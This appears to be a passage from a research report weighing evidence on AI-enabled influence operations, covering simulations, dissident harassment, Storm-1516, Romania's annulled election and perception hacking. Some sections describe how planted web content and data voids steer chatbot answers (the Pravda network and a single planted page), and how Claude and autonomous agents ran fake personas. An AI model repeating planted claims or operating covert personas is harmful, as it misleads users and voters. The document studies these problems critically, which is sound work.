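Researchers can simulate the same population with and without a campaign. *IO Factory* does this with AI agents on a simulated social network. Each main test used 10,000 civilians, and the campaign runs added 1,000 operators who posted, commented and adapted their tactics. The researchers repeated each pair of runs 13 times.

When a civilian sees a post, another AI model rates how relevant and persuasive it is. A fixed rule then multiplies that rating by the civilian's trust in the source and several other factors, including a discount for posts the civilian has already seen. The product is the change in the civilian's opinion on a scale from 0 to 10. Compared with runs without operators, the campaigns raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 each and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34.

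The statistical significance of these results shows only that they did not depend on chance differences between runs, not that people would react as the rule prescribes. Under the rule the developers wrote, relevant, persuasive posts move opinions, so a campaign that reaches enough civilians is almost bound to work. Reaching them was also easy, because there was one operator for every ten civilians, and about half the population interacted with an operator's material. In a country with 10 million adults, the same ratio would take a million fake accounts. The Malaysian platform that Anthropic exposed had about 1,000 and apparently reached no authentic community. The developers write that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion".

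Simulations are more useful for finding out which assumptions matter. A researcher could make the operators' accounts less visible, or the civilians less trusting, and see how much of the effect disappears. Simulations can also show that share of conversation is a poor measure of persuasion. Trust in Russia and support for eating insects rose by the same amount, but the simulated civilians wrote almost three times as many posts about Russia, so that measure would have made the Russian campaign look much more persuasive.

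Researchers could also test their methods on a simulation, where they know the true effect in advance. They could have a simulated troll farm change exactly 0.2% of the population, concentrate its posts on a few users as the Internet Research Agency's were, and survey 1,496 civilians before and after. If the survey missed the effect in 95 of 100 runs, a null result from a similar real survey would do little to rule out an effect that small. Before researchers could use the simulator to estimate the size of real effects, it would have to reproduce patterns measured outside it, such as the week-long jumps in talk about Zelenskyy. *IO Factory* leaves comparisons with real observations to later work.

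## What harm can an operation do without persuading many people?

Reach multiplied by persuasive effect gives an estimate of how many people an operation persuaded, but some operations can do harm while persuading almost no one. Their operators can frighten one critic into silence, get a story to a legislator, plant a claim where a chatbot will find it, befriend strangers over several months, or alarm a court into cancelling an election. View counts are a poor measure of the harm in all of these cases.

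AI's contribution to these harms varies. It is essential if the harm could not have happened without it, helpful if it made the harm worse or cheaper to cause, and incidental if the outcome would have been much the same without it.

### Intimidation

A user pasted status reports on Chinese "cyber special operations" into ChatGPT, and the reports are largely about silencing particular people. OpenAI found references to more than 100 tactics, including attacks on dissidents' mental health and pressure on their families. One website published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. The user also described using over 50 fake accounts against a single pro-Taiwan account on X, whose owner received terrorist images by direct message. In another case, plain-clothes officers reportedly put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then circulated photographs of the posters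 as if they were genuine.

According to the user, some dissidents lost followers, posted less or gave up entirely. OpenAI wrote that these claims "should not be taken lightly", but it could not verify most of them. The pro-Taiwan account and those of two other targets, Li Ying (known as "Teacher Li") and Hui Bo, were still active at the end of November 2025. The user's claim could still be true, because OpenAI did not name the people who had supposedly given up.

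The evidence is firmer that the harassment made some critics harder to find. The user claimed that operators had created fake copies of Hui's X account, and OpenAI found that a search for his name returned fake accounts instead of the real one. OpenAI also found five accounts impersonating him on Bluesky, all created on the same day in December 2024.

Harassment should be measured by its effect on the target. Suppose a dissident posts 20 times a week before the harassment and five times a week afterwards, while similar dissidents who were not targeted go from 20 posts to 16. The harassment probably reduced the dissident's posting by about 11 posts a week. Researchers would also need to interview other critics who saw the harassment and kept quiet, because posting data can't show what they chose not to write.

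The user described using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, and said that some false complaints to platforms included AI-generated "screenshots" as evidence. AI may have helped most with profiling, since it could let one officer follow critics in several languages. But putting up posters outside a family's home still takes police officers, and the 2023 US complaint against Chinese officers described similar harassment, most of which predated ChatGPT.

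### A story that reaches a legislator

In November 2023, Storm-1516 spread a false story that Zelenskyy's associates had used $75 million in stolen military aid to buy him yachts. JD Vance, then a senator and now the US vice president, repeated it when explaining why he opposed further aid, according to Meduza. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of the House of Representatives, shared it too.

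A senator's opinion matters more than an ordinary reader's because senators vote on aid. But Vance had already opposed aid to Ukraine during his 2022 election campaign, so the story probably just gave him an example to support his view. The evidence that it affected the wider debate is slightly better. After Zelenskyy met senators in Washington that December, the Republican Thom Tillis said that the fear of aid money paying for yachts had come up, and that Zelenskyy had dispelled it. Nobody has shown that the story changed a vote, and Congress approved about $61 billion in aid the following April, after months of delay that had much more to do with a dispute over border policy.

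Researchers could test whether the story influenced legislators by comparing what they said and how they voted before and after it appeared, paying most attention to those who had been undecided. A previously supportive senator citing the yachts when voting no would be strong evidence of influence. Vance's remark puts the operation in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, but it would be almost no evidence that the story influenced legislators.

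AI probably mattered little to the yacht story. A model rewrote other news for DC Weekly, which carried the story, but there is no evidence that a model invented it. AI could matter more to the campaign as a whole, because an operator who releases many stories needs only one to reach a politician. Bloomberg counted over 190 fabricated stories since August 2023, and the network produced them twice as fast in early 2026 as a year earlier. Maitland and Lee (2025) found in *400 and Counting* that Storm-1516 spread 24 false claims about the war in Ukraine in 2025, while the state outlets RT and Sputnik together spread 15.

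### Planted claims in AI answers

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The real former student said he was not the man in the video, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). Researchers linked the video, which was probably AI-generated, to Storm-1516. It drew more than 850,000 views in a day before X suspended the account that posted it.

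Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim when asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. AI Overview, which puts a summary above Google's search results, cited pages that did not mention the claim. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, former US intelligence official Jessica Brandt argued that chatbots gave the claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post" and helped it reach a much broader audience than a meme could.

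The point about authority is plausible, but the point about audience is an assumption, because only Google and Microsoft know how many people asked. Many who asked had probably already seen or heard about the video, and the chatbot could make a doubtful rumour look like a fact just as they were trying to check it.

Talarico won, becoming the first Democrat elected to the Senate from Texas since 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). The video may still have reduced his margin. Combining the companies' records with an experiment would give a useful estimate of how many people the AI tools misled. For example, if 20,000 people asked about the accusation, half got the false answer, and that answer made belief in the accusation ten percentage points more common, the tools would have misled about 1,000 people. All three figures are invented,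 but the companies could supply the first two.

This route depends on AI because a chatbot delivers the claim, though the operators may never use a model themselves. Brandt thought it was unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or benefiting from them by accident.

### Does the Pravda network shape chatbot answers?

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. By one estimate, it published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, therefore suspected that the network was flooding the web with claims so that large language models would repeat them, a tactic they called "LLM grooming".

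The claims could enter a chatbot's answer if a developer includes the articles in the model's training data, or if the chatbot finds them when it searches the web. Either can also happen indirectly, through pages that cite the sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) noted that Wikipedia pages cited them, and developers commonly train models on Wikipedia.

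NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. It presented this as proof that the tactic worked. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), found that only 5% of answers supported the claims. They blamed data voids, subjects on which little reliable information exists.

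Two tests help explain the difference. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard on recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The Global Disinformation Index asked two models only about data voids in its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

| Test | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
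| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 false claims, each put neutrally, as if true, and by someone trying to generate misinformation | 450 from ten chatbots | 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions: five from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five on obscure ones | 416 from four chatbots | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 false claims, each put neutrally and as if true | 180 from six chatbots | About 75% debunked the claim |
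| GDI, 2026 | Only subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 from two models | About 70% repeated the claim, often with attribution or a caveat |

The questions explain much of the variation in the results. A third of NewsGuard's 2025 questions imitated someone trying to produce misinformation, and NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a warning. GDI's figure also includes answers that repeat a claim with a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of its answers that repeated one, and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

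The audit by Alyukov and colleagues, which they called preliminary, is also limited because they asked each chatbot the same 13 questions eight times. The 416 answers are therefore weak evidence about other claims. The two 2025 studies agree more closely on how often the Pravda network appeared. About 12% of the answers NewsGuard collected linked to false stories on Pravda sites, and 8% of those Alyukov and colleagues collected referred to the network's sites. Only four of those 34 references supported a false claim.

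The best evidence on whether the sites cause the false answers comes from a small test in which GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's search results. Such sites appeared in 30 of 34 matched sets of results without the block and in one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely differed (10 and 13 of 34). The sample is too small to rule out a difference. Claude may also have found the same claims elsewhere, since the Pravda network mostly republishes other people's material.

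Grooming and data voids are compatible explanations, because an operator can create a void by inventing an event that no reliable outlet has covered. When GDI asked about Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russian state media falsely claimed Russia had captured, Mistral sometimes confirmed the capture. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) found that pages planted in data voids appeared in 31% of answers, and that a single page could be enough. If one page is enough, publishing millions of articles may be largely wasted effort.

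The evidence about training data comes mostly from China. Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) summarises a study in Nature that found state-scripted news in a common training dataset at 41 times the rate of Chinese-language Wikipedia entries. Further training on that news made an openly available model more favourable to the government. Messing, one of the study's authors, later found that newer models completed phrases from state media more often than the models in the original study did. But these findings concern a government that controls its country's press and exerts this influence mostly through open propaganda. Nobody has shown that the Pravda network has had a similar effect.

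Some developers are taking precautions without waiting for proof. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites NewsGuard's audit as a reason for filtering the network out of a new model's training data. This filtering takes little effort and would be sensible even if the audit overstated the problem.

How much AI adds to this harm depends on what people would have used instead. In NPR's experiment, false claims went unchallenged less often in chatbot answers than on the first page of ordinary search results, and more often in the AI summaries above search results. On that evidence, switching from a search engine to a chatbot reduces a person's exposure to planted claims, while relying on an AI summary increases it.

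### Slow relationship-building

In 2025, Anthropic exposed an influence-as-a-service network that used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on X and Facebook for several clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when each persona should comment on, like or share other users' posts. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their content went viral, but Anthropic thought the operators wanted to build lasting relationships, which measures of viral spread don't capture.

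Anthropic was right about the blind spot, but it did not show that the method worked. A single like counts as engagement. If 100 personas dealt with 30,000 accounts, each had about 300 contacts, which suggests acquaintances more than friends. The eight-week experiment with hidden chatbot persuasion gives another reason for doubt, although its users were talking to software, not to someone they took for a friend.

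A better measure would start with the number of real people who replied to a persona repeatedly over several months. Researchers could then check whether those people's posts moved towards the client's position more than the posts of similar members of the same communities who had never interacted with a persona. The platforms have the records needed for this, while Anthropic could mainly see what Claude wrote and decided.

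AI was more important here than in the other operations run by people with a staff or a police force behind them. Claude cheaply did the tedious work of keeping 100 characters consistent and choosing what each should react to every day. But AI was not strictly essential, since the Internet Research Agency had employees run fake American personas in shifts in 2016. AI mainly let a private firm offer the same service with far fewer people.

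### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. On 4 December, the president declassified intelligence documents describing a coordinated TikTok campaign for him, which used paid influencers and about 25,000 accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, after some Romanians abroad had begun voting in the second round, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election.

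The documents contained evidence of coordinated, undeclared promotion and suggested Russian involvement, but they did not prove that Russia ran the campaign or estimate how many votes the promotion won. The Romanian investigative site Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had paid for one influencer campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu.

The court held that undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology had distorted voters' free choice and the candidates' equal chances. It did not rely on a vote estimate either. A court can reach that conclusion without knowing whether the breach of the rules changed the result. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone.

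The vote totals show why the missing estimate matters. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the candidate in third place. If his TikTok supporters would otherwise have stayed at home, the campaign would have needed to win him about one in six of his votes to put him in the second round. But only about 2,700 votes separated second place from third, so a much smaller effect could have changed who his opponent was, if the campaign had drawn more votes from one of those candidates than from the other.

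Researchers could use TikTok's records to narrow the uncertainty. They could compare districts where the boosted videos were shown unusually often with similar districts where they were not, and check whether Georgescu's vote differed by more than earlier results would predict. They would also need to count the harm done by the annulment, including the loss of more than nine million people's votes and any loss of trust in elections. That harm came from the court's response, which may still have been justified because letting a tainted result stand also does harm.

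The court mentioned AI in its ruling, but the published evidence was mainly about coordinated accounts, paid influencers and TikTok's recommendations. The recommendation system is a form of AI, but it belongs to the platform. On this evidence, the campaigners' use of AI models was incidental.

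## Why do measured reach and perceived impact diverge?

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled an election without an estimate of how many votes the TikTok campaign had won. Voters, journalists and politicians usually judge influence operations on similarly limited evidence, and they tend to assume larger effects than the disclosures support. They may misread the figures, assume that strangers are easy to fool, or listen to people who benefit from making the threat seem large, including operators who exaggerate their own influence. Alternatively, they may be roughly right, and the measurements too narrow to capture the full effect.

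Part of the gap arises because most polls measure worry, and people can reasonably worry about something they consider unlikely. Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, compared this to a smoke detector, which is more useful if it gives some false alarms than if it misses a fire. Someone could accept that Dark Clark changed few minds and still call covert propaganda a major threat.

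### Output mistaken for influence

In August 2023, Meta exposed the Chinese network Spamouflage as the "largest known" operation of its kind. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Meta report spotlights ‘largest known’ foreign influence effort across social media platforms* (2023), many of the comments on its posts came from other Spamouflage accounts, so the network's size partly reflected its own internal activity. The same article reported Senator Mark Warner's concern about the impact such campaigns could have before an election. Warner was talking about future campaigns and platforms spending less on safety work, and did not claim that Spamouflage had changed any votes. But a reader who sees "largest" and "impact" in the same article can easily infer that the network's size made it influential.

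Running totals, such as Meta's count of at least 135 countries that influence networks have targeted, invite the same mistake.

Even an accurate count of people who believed a story would overstate its influence because, as Sacha Altay told PsyPost, people can accept a claim without changing their attitudes or behaviour.

If the gap arose because people mistake the number of accounts and posts in a disclosure for reach, perceived impact would rise with those numbers regardless of engagement, and would fall when a disclosure gave the number of real readers first. Nobody seems to have tested this. The alarming headlines of June 2026 suggest that this mistake cannot fully explain the gap, because the campaigns they covered were tiny.

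### The third-person effect

In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the "third-person effect", people's tendency to think that media sway others more than themselves. In one of his examples, from the Second World War, Japanese forces dropped leaflets on a unit of black American soldiers with white officers on Iwo Jima, urging the soldiers not to risk their lives for white men. The Americans withdrew the unit the next day. There was no sign that the leaflets had affected the soldiers, but the officers acted on how they expected the soldiers to feel.

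Altay and Acerbi tested whether the same assumption lies behind fear of misinformation. In February 2022 they asked 300 people in Britain and 302 in the United States how serious a problem false news was. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well they themselves, their friends and family, and people in general could recognise it. The British participants rated themselves 5.1 on average, their friends and family 4.2, and people in general 3.5. The American figures were almost identical.

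Altay and Acerbi found that people who thought others were more vulnerable to misinformation than themselves tended to worry about it more. The correlation was 0.28 in Britain and 0.30 in the United States, while none of the four other factors they tested went above 0.17. The belief that people in general are vulnerable accounted for most of the link. Opinions of friends and family had no significant connection with worry.

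Altay and Acerbi found only a weak link between fear of new technology and worry about misinformation in Britain (0.16) and none in the United States (0.01). But they ran their surveys before ChatGPT came out, and attitudes to technology may now be a bigger reason why people overrate operations that use AI.

Their result is a correlation, so the cause could run the other way. People who hear constant warnings about false news may conclude that some people must believe it. The result is also modest, since all five factors together explained about 10% of the variation in worry.

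It is also unclear whether people overestimate others' vulnerability to misinformation or underestimate their own. In the surveys, 77% of participants thought that people in general were more vulnerable than they were themselves. If they were comparing themselves with the typical person, at most half of the population could be right, although many participants were graduates and may really have been less vulnerable than average. Altay and Acerbi think people underrate others, because participants in most experiments are fairly good at spotting false news and distrust the sites that publish it. USC (2021), a commentary from the University of Southern California's election-security project, described a study of 8,200 people which found that as many as three in four Americans overestimate their own ability to spot false headlines. If overconfidence explains most of the gap, people may be judging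 others accurately and misjudging only themselves.

If the third-person effect drives perceived impact, people's worry should depend more on their opinion of strangers than on the evidence about any operation. Consistent with this, Altay and Acerbi cite a finding that a country's level of fear about misinformation is unrelated to how common misinformation is there. But they asked about false news in general, and nobody has repeated their test with a covert campaign.

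### Who gains from a large threat?

Operators have the clearest motive to exaggerate. Nimmo and Gleicher (2023) wrote in *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report, Fourth Quarter 2022* that private actors were behind the two largest covert operations about the war in Ukraine that Meta had disrupted. Governments that hire such firms can deny involvement, but the firms have to impress their clients. Nimmo and Gleicher called the result "client-facing perception hacking". The inflated dashboard in Malaysia and the false credits that Dark Clark's operators claimed look like examples of this.

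Claims of influence sometimes persist after the firm that made them has closed. Wanless noted that former staff of the disgraced political consultancy Cambridge Analytica insisted that their use of harvested data had swayed votes in the 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum, but had not provided measurements to support this.

The people who expose or discuss operations have mixed motives.

| Who | Gains from a large threat | Gains from a small threat |
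|---|---|---|
| Operators | Contracts, budgets, promotion | Less attention from investigators |
| Security firms | Customers | Little, unless they sell reassurance |
| AI companies | Credit for catching it, and a reputation for powerful models | Evidence that their products do little harm |
| Researchers | Grants and publicity | Credit for deflating a scare |
| Journalists | Readers | The occasional debunking story |
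| Politicians | A foreign explanation for defeat or opposition | No doubts about an election they won |

For most of these groups, the evidence shows a motive to exaggerate but not that they do so. For journalists, there is also evidence that alarming headlines could attract shares. In a second pair of surveys, Altay and Acerbi showed 300 people in Britain and 299 in the United States alarming headlines that prominent news outlets had run about misinformation. Those who scored one point higher on the worry scale were about half a point more willing to share the headlines, on a six-point scale. Editors who want their stories shared therefore have a reason to run such headlines. But few people who say they would share a headline do so when given the chance, so the real reward may be smaller.

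Politicians' accusations may also affect how people see the threat. *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2024) reports a survey that asked 604 Americans how big a problem made-up news was, on a scale from 1 to 7. Republicans averaged 5.2 and everyone else 5.7. Republicans were also more likely to agree that politicians similar to themselves are often falsely accused of spreading misinformation. People who expect their own side to be accused seem less likely to see a threat, regardless of the evidence about reach.

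If incentives explain the gap, the largest estimates of an operation should come from those who gain most from them. Investigators have checked operators' claims against their posts and often found the claims exaggerated or unfounded. Comparing estimates from security firms, AI companies and independent researchers would require a set of operations that all of them had assessed.

### Perception hacking in 2018

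Some operators boast to the public instead of a client. This tactic, called perception hacking, gains them influence by making people believe that an operation is larger or more effective than it is. Good Morning America reported that in 2022 Meta was watching for attempts to use it to create unjustified fears about the security of US elections.

The standard example comes from the US midterm elections of 6 November 2018. On the Friday before the vote, someone registered a website in the name of a Russian company that US prosecutors had linked to the funding of the Internet Research Agency, according to The Washington Times (2018). Over the weekend, a Twitter account sent ThinkProgress, a news site, a link to the website. The page displayed a countdown to the election and a message telling Americans that their intelligence agencies were "powerless" against "thousands of accounts" spreading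 propaganda day and night.

Meanwhile, acting on a tip it received from the FBI on the Sunday, Facebook blocked a set of suspicious accounts on the Monday and announced that it had done so. On election day the people behind the website published a list of nearly a hundred Instagram accounts that they said were theirs, and added that Facebook and the intelligence agencies had found only one twenty-fifth of the whole. That would mean about 2,500 accounts in all, but they offered no evidence of the rest.

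These accounts had many followers, although some retellings dismiss them as worthless. *More Information About Last Week's Takedowns* (Gleicher, 2018) reports that Facebook removed 99 Instagram accounts, 36 Facebook accounts and six Pages. About 1.25 million people followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, and just over 600,000 of them were in the United States. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* (2018) found that one fan account for the comedian John Oliver had over 95,000 followers. Most of the AI-enabled operations had much smaller followings.

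Many of the accounts posted mainly about celebrities or other harmless subjects, apparently to build an audience for later. Even if every American follower voted, they made up only about half a percent of the more than 110 million voters. WISH-TV's *After FBI tip, Facebook says it uncovered Russian meddling in US election*, a news report from 2020, described the trolls' known online efforts around the midterms as "halting and small".

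It is also uncertain who ran the accounts. Gleicher wrote that they may have had a connection to the Internet Research Agency but that Facebook was not best placed to say. Facebook had already blocked most of the accounts on the website's list and blocked the rest after its own investigation, which suggests that whoever compiled the list had inside knowledge of at least part of the network.

Nobody measured whether the boast of "thousands" of accounts worked. Gleicher credited officials, companies, researchers and journalists with countering it together. News outlets did repeat the claim, though mostly with skepticism. A useful test would have asked Americans, in the days before and after the boast, whether they thought Russian accounts could swing the election result.

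Public perception hacking probably explains little of the usual gap between measured reach and perceived impact, because it requires operators to draw attention to themselves, and nearly all the operators in the AI companies' disclosures were hiding. Critics can build an operator's reputation even when the operator isn't seeking attention. Nimmo observed that the Islamic State owed much of its reputation for online skill to the many articles written against it. The rumour about the Yandex strikes also made Russian influence look enormous, and there is no evidence that Russian operators started it.

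### When the public may be closer to the truth

The measurements could also be missing real effects. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) distinguishes researchers who see a serious threat, those who see little effect and consider the alarm harmful, and those who find that some falsehoods have effects in some circumstances. If the last group is right, a typical operation could achieve nothing while an unusual one achieves a lot.

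Most estimates describe the effect on the average citizen, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledged, and this can hide a large effect on a fringe. Suppose that 2% of a country's 10 million adults belong to communities that see an operation's material every day, and that it converts one in five of them, or 40,000 people. National opinion would move by 0.4 percentage points. A survey of 1,500 adults would include about 30 people from those communities and about six converts, too few to distinguish from chance.

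Jungherr and Rauchfleisch excluded some countries from their argument. They expect disinformation to matter more in countries with weaker media and democratic institutions, such as Myanmar and the Philippines, and in Ukraine and Taiwan, where foreign operations use many channels at once. Most of the evidence for small effects comes from the United States and Britain. View counts also miss influence through private chats, legislators and slowly built relationships, which is another reason for caution.

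Wanless suggested that studying single campaigns may be the wrong approach, and that researchers might learn more from how people use information over years. Ten operations whose individual effects are too small to detect could together have an effect that a survey could measure. But so could ten advertising campaigns or ten years of partisan television, and separating the operations' effect from theirs would be harder than studying one operation.

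If the public were right for these reasons, investigators who obtained private messages or platform records for low-rated operations would keep finding harm, and the public would be most alarmed by operations that use such routes. Investigators have had too little access to check the first prediction. The headlines of 2026 don't match the second well, since tiny campaigns on X drew stronger claims of impact than a hoax that reached the Peruvian press. People may still be roughly right about the size of the threat, but if so, it is not because they have seen evidence that investigators lack.

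### What alarm does by itself

In the rest of their experiment, run in May 2022, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch tested whether exaggeration does harm. They had 596 Americans read an alarming article about disinformation and 590 read a balanced one. Both articles cited the same studies in almost the same words, but the balanced one added research showing that online disinformation has limited reach and effects. The table shows how much each group's average differed from that of the 604 people who read nothing, on seven-point scales. A dagger marks differences that could be due to chance.

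| | Alarming article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up news is a problem | +0.17 | −0.81 |
| Satisfaction with US democracy | −0.19 | 0.00† |
| Support for restricting online speech | +0.19 | +0.02† |
| Exempting politicians and news outlets from fact-checking | −0.16† | −0.05† |
| Accepting election results | −0.10† | +0.08† |
| Support for open debate | −0.10† | +0.01† |
| Support for democracy as a system | −0.03† | +0.04† |

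The alarming article made people slightly less satisfied with democracy and slightly more supportive of restricting speech. Both results were barely statistically significant, and the true effects could be close to zero. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect such effects to build up because people hear warnings all the time. That is possible, but participants who read no article already rated the problem at 5.6 out of 7, which leaves little room for further warnings to raise that rating.

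The largest number in the table is the fall of 0.57 standard deviations in perceived threat after people read the balanced article. This is larger than the shift in views on basic income that the open chatbot conversation produced. A few paragraphs of context can apparently lower people's estimate of the danger substantially, at least for the few minutes before they answer the questions.

Another study, of 2,177 Americans just before the 2022 midterms, was less encouraging. It used infographics that described online election misinformation as widespread or rare, and as persuasive or not. People told it was widespread were 0.26 points less satisfied with democracy than people who saw no infographic, and people told it was both rare and unpersuasive were 0.38 points less satisfied. This last group also found its infographic less credible than the other groups found theirs, so some may have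 rejected it. Alternatively, any mention of misinformation may remind people of what they dislike about politics. It is not yet clear that careful reporting avoids the harm.

Altay and Acerbi listed other possible harms of alarm, citing research in which warnings about deepfakes also made people doubt genuine videos. They saw benefits too, since alarm can push social media companies to act and to share data with researchers, but they expected these benefits to shrink once the public knows about the problem. People who show a stronger third-person effect are more likely to support censorship, but a meta-analysis they cite found that this link is small at best.

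### Which explanations hold up?

The third-person effect has the best direct evidence as a cause of public worry. Altay and Acerbi found it in two countries, but it explains less than a tenth of the differences in worry between people. Among the incentives, exaggeration by operators is the best documented. Their claims reach the public only when someone repeats them without checking, so they probably affect clients and officials who read intercepted reports more than they affect survey respondents.

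People plausibly misread large counts. This would be easy to test, but surprisingly nobody has done so with a real disclosure. There is one clear case of public perception hacking, but nobody has measured its effect. Influence operations may also have hidden effects, but testing for them would require records that only platforms and AI companies can see. Nobody has yet shown that such effects account for what the public believes.

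## How should the gap affect which risks get priority?

People who accept the same reach figures can disagree about priorities. Some conclude that other risks deserve more attention. Some expect AI agents to make future operations very different from past ones. Others would protect the outlets and influencers that carry covert material rather than try to detect AI-written text.

### Does attention belong elsewhere?

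In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half of the world's population could vote. They found that AI had mattered much less than forecasters feared, mainly because mass persuasion is hard with any tool. Campaigns, parties and interest groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US election cycle. Yet Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. The average effect was also zero in nine experiments of their own. Commercial advertising has only a small effect too, with a 1% increase in a company's advertising budget typically raising sales by about 0.1%.

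Simon and Altay would rather officials and journalists spent their time on purges of voter rolls, intimidation of election workers and attacks on the press, because they think these probably do more damage to elections than AI does. One reason is that a covert operation has far less money than a presidential campaign.

Simon and Altay's argument is strong on presidential votes and weaker on other subjects. Most voters already have a view of the candidates, but operators can choose a topic on which readers have none, as with the false claim that Saudi Arabia would help pay for a border wall. The 2024 elections also came before the models that beat champion debaters, although the eight-week experiment with a hidden chatbot supports their argument.

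Attention taken away from influence operations does not always move to a more important problem. A legislature that drops a bill on deepfakes can take up voter rolls instead, but if OpenAI disbanded its team of investigators, they would not start monitoring polling stations. Simon and Altay also list AI-assisted harassment, such as fake nude images that humiliate women in public life, among the neglected harms. So even on their account, some AI-enabled operations deserve more attention, though not because of their effect on elections.

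### Is past reach a poor guide?

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect AI to change how influence operations work as well as how much they publish (*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026). They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

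Schroeder and colleagues accept that the Internet Research Agency's tweets had no detectable effect in 2016, but see its reliance on human staff as a limit that AI can remove. A swarm of AI accounts could test thousands of versions of a message, keep the ones that work and stay in a community for months. It could also fake agreement. People adjust their opinions towards what their peers seem to think, so a few hundred apparently independent voices in several communities might persuade readers who would ignore a single post. The researchers expect these harms to depend on how platforms rank posts and earn money.

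In *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported for the *New York Times* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used freely downloadable Chinese models to run hundreds of agents, which opened fake accounts on several platforms and posted with minimal human involvement. This is good evidence that agents can handle every stage of a campaign, but it doesn't show that real people paid attention, and the reporters described the campaigns as crude.

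That fits a Graphika report from a year earlier, *Cheap Tricks*, in which Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) wrote that researchers had expected AI to make operations more sophisticated, but that so far it had increased the speed and scale of production instead. The World Economic Forum has called the danger of swarms "not hypothetical", but its example was a simulation in which 500 AI agents coordinated among themselves to promote a candidate. The simulation did not show that agents can win over voters.

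The main objection is that operators have rarely lacked material. The Malaysian platform had about 1,000 fake accounts and apparently reached nobody, and giving each account a better memory would not by itself have brought readers. Competition would make readers harder to reach, because ten swarms working on the same voters would divide roughly the same hours of attention between them.

The forecast also risks being impossible to disprove, because a believer can dismiss every small audience as belonging to the old kind of operation. Proponents could avoid this by naming a result that would change their minds. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) helps by defining swarms along dimensions that vary by degree, so researchers can rate how swarm-like each operation is and check whether higher-rated ones reach more people. The paper uses Mali and Ethiopia as its cases and considers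 how a shortage of training data in African languages may limit both defenders' tools and operators' models.

### Should defenders guard the channels?

Every operation that reached Category 4 or higher in 2026 did so through a news outlet or broadcaster. Jessica Brandt, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, traced the same pattern through three US elections. In 2016, Russian operatives used an invented person to place articles on real alternative news sites. In 2020 they recruited freelance journalists who did not know who they were working for, and in 2024 they channelled money to prominent right-leaning influencers. All three campaigns gained somebody else's audience and credibility, and the first two came before ChatGPT.

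Defences against this can take little effort. An editor could have called the University of Bergen, where "Dr Manuel Godsin" supposedly studied, before publishing his article. Influencers can ask who is behind a sponsor, and researchers can check who owns a new think tank before citing it.

European governments are also focusing on distribution. According to EU DisinfoLab, France's media regulator has formally ordered Meta, Telegram and X to block the accounts of sanctioned Russian media in the country. It will also require leading online video creators to follow the same rules on political balance as television during the 2027 presidential election. But these measures apply to known broadcasters and real creators, so neither would have stopped Dark Clark, whose research centre appeared to be independent.

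Officials could do harm by intervening in these channels, because most of them are legitimate. A government that decides which commentators a newspaper may print gains power over the press, even if it began by targeting foreign impostors. Checks by editors avoid this problem. A defence aimed at channels would also miss operations that need no audience, such as the harassment of dissidents. It would miss some of AI's contribution too, since fluent English may be what gets an invented journalist past an editor.

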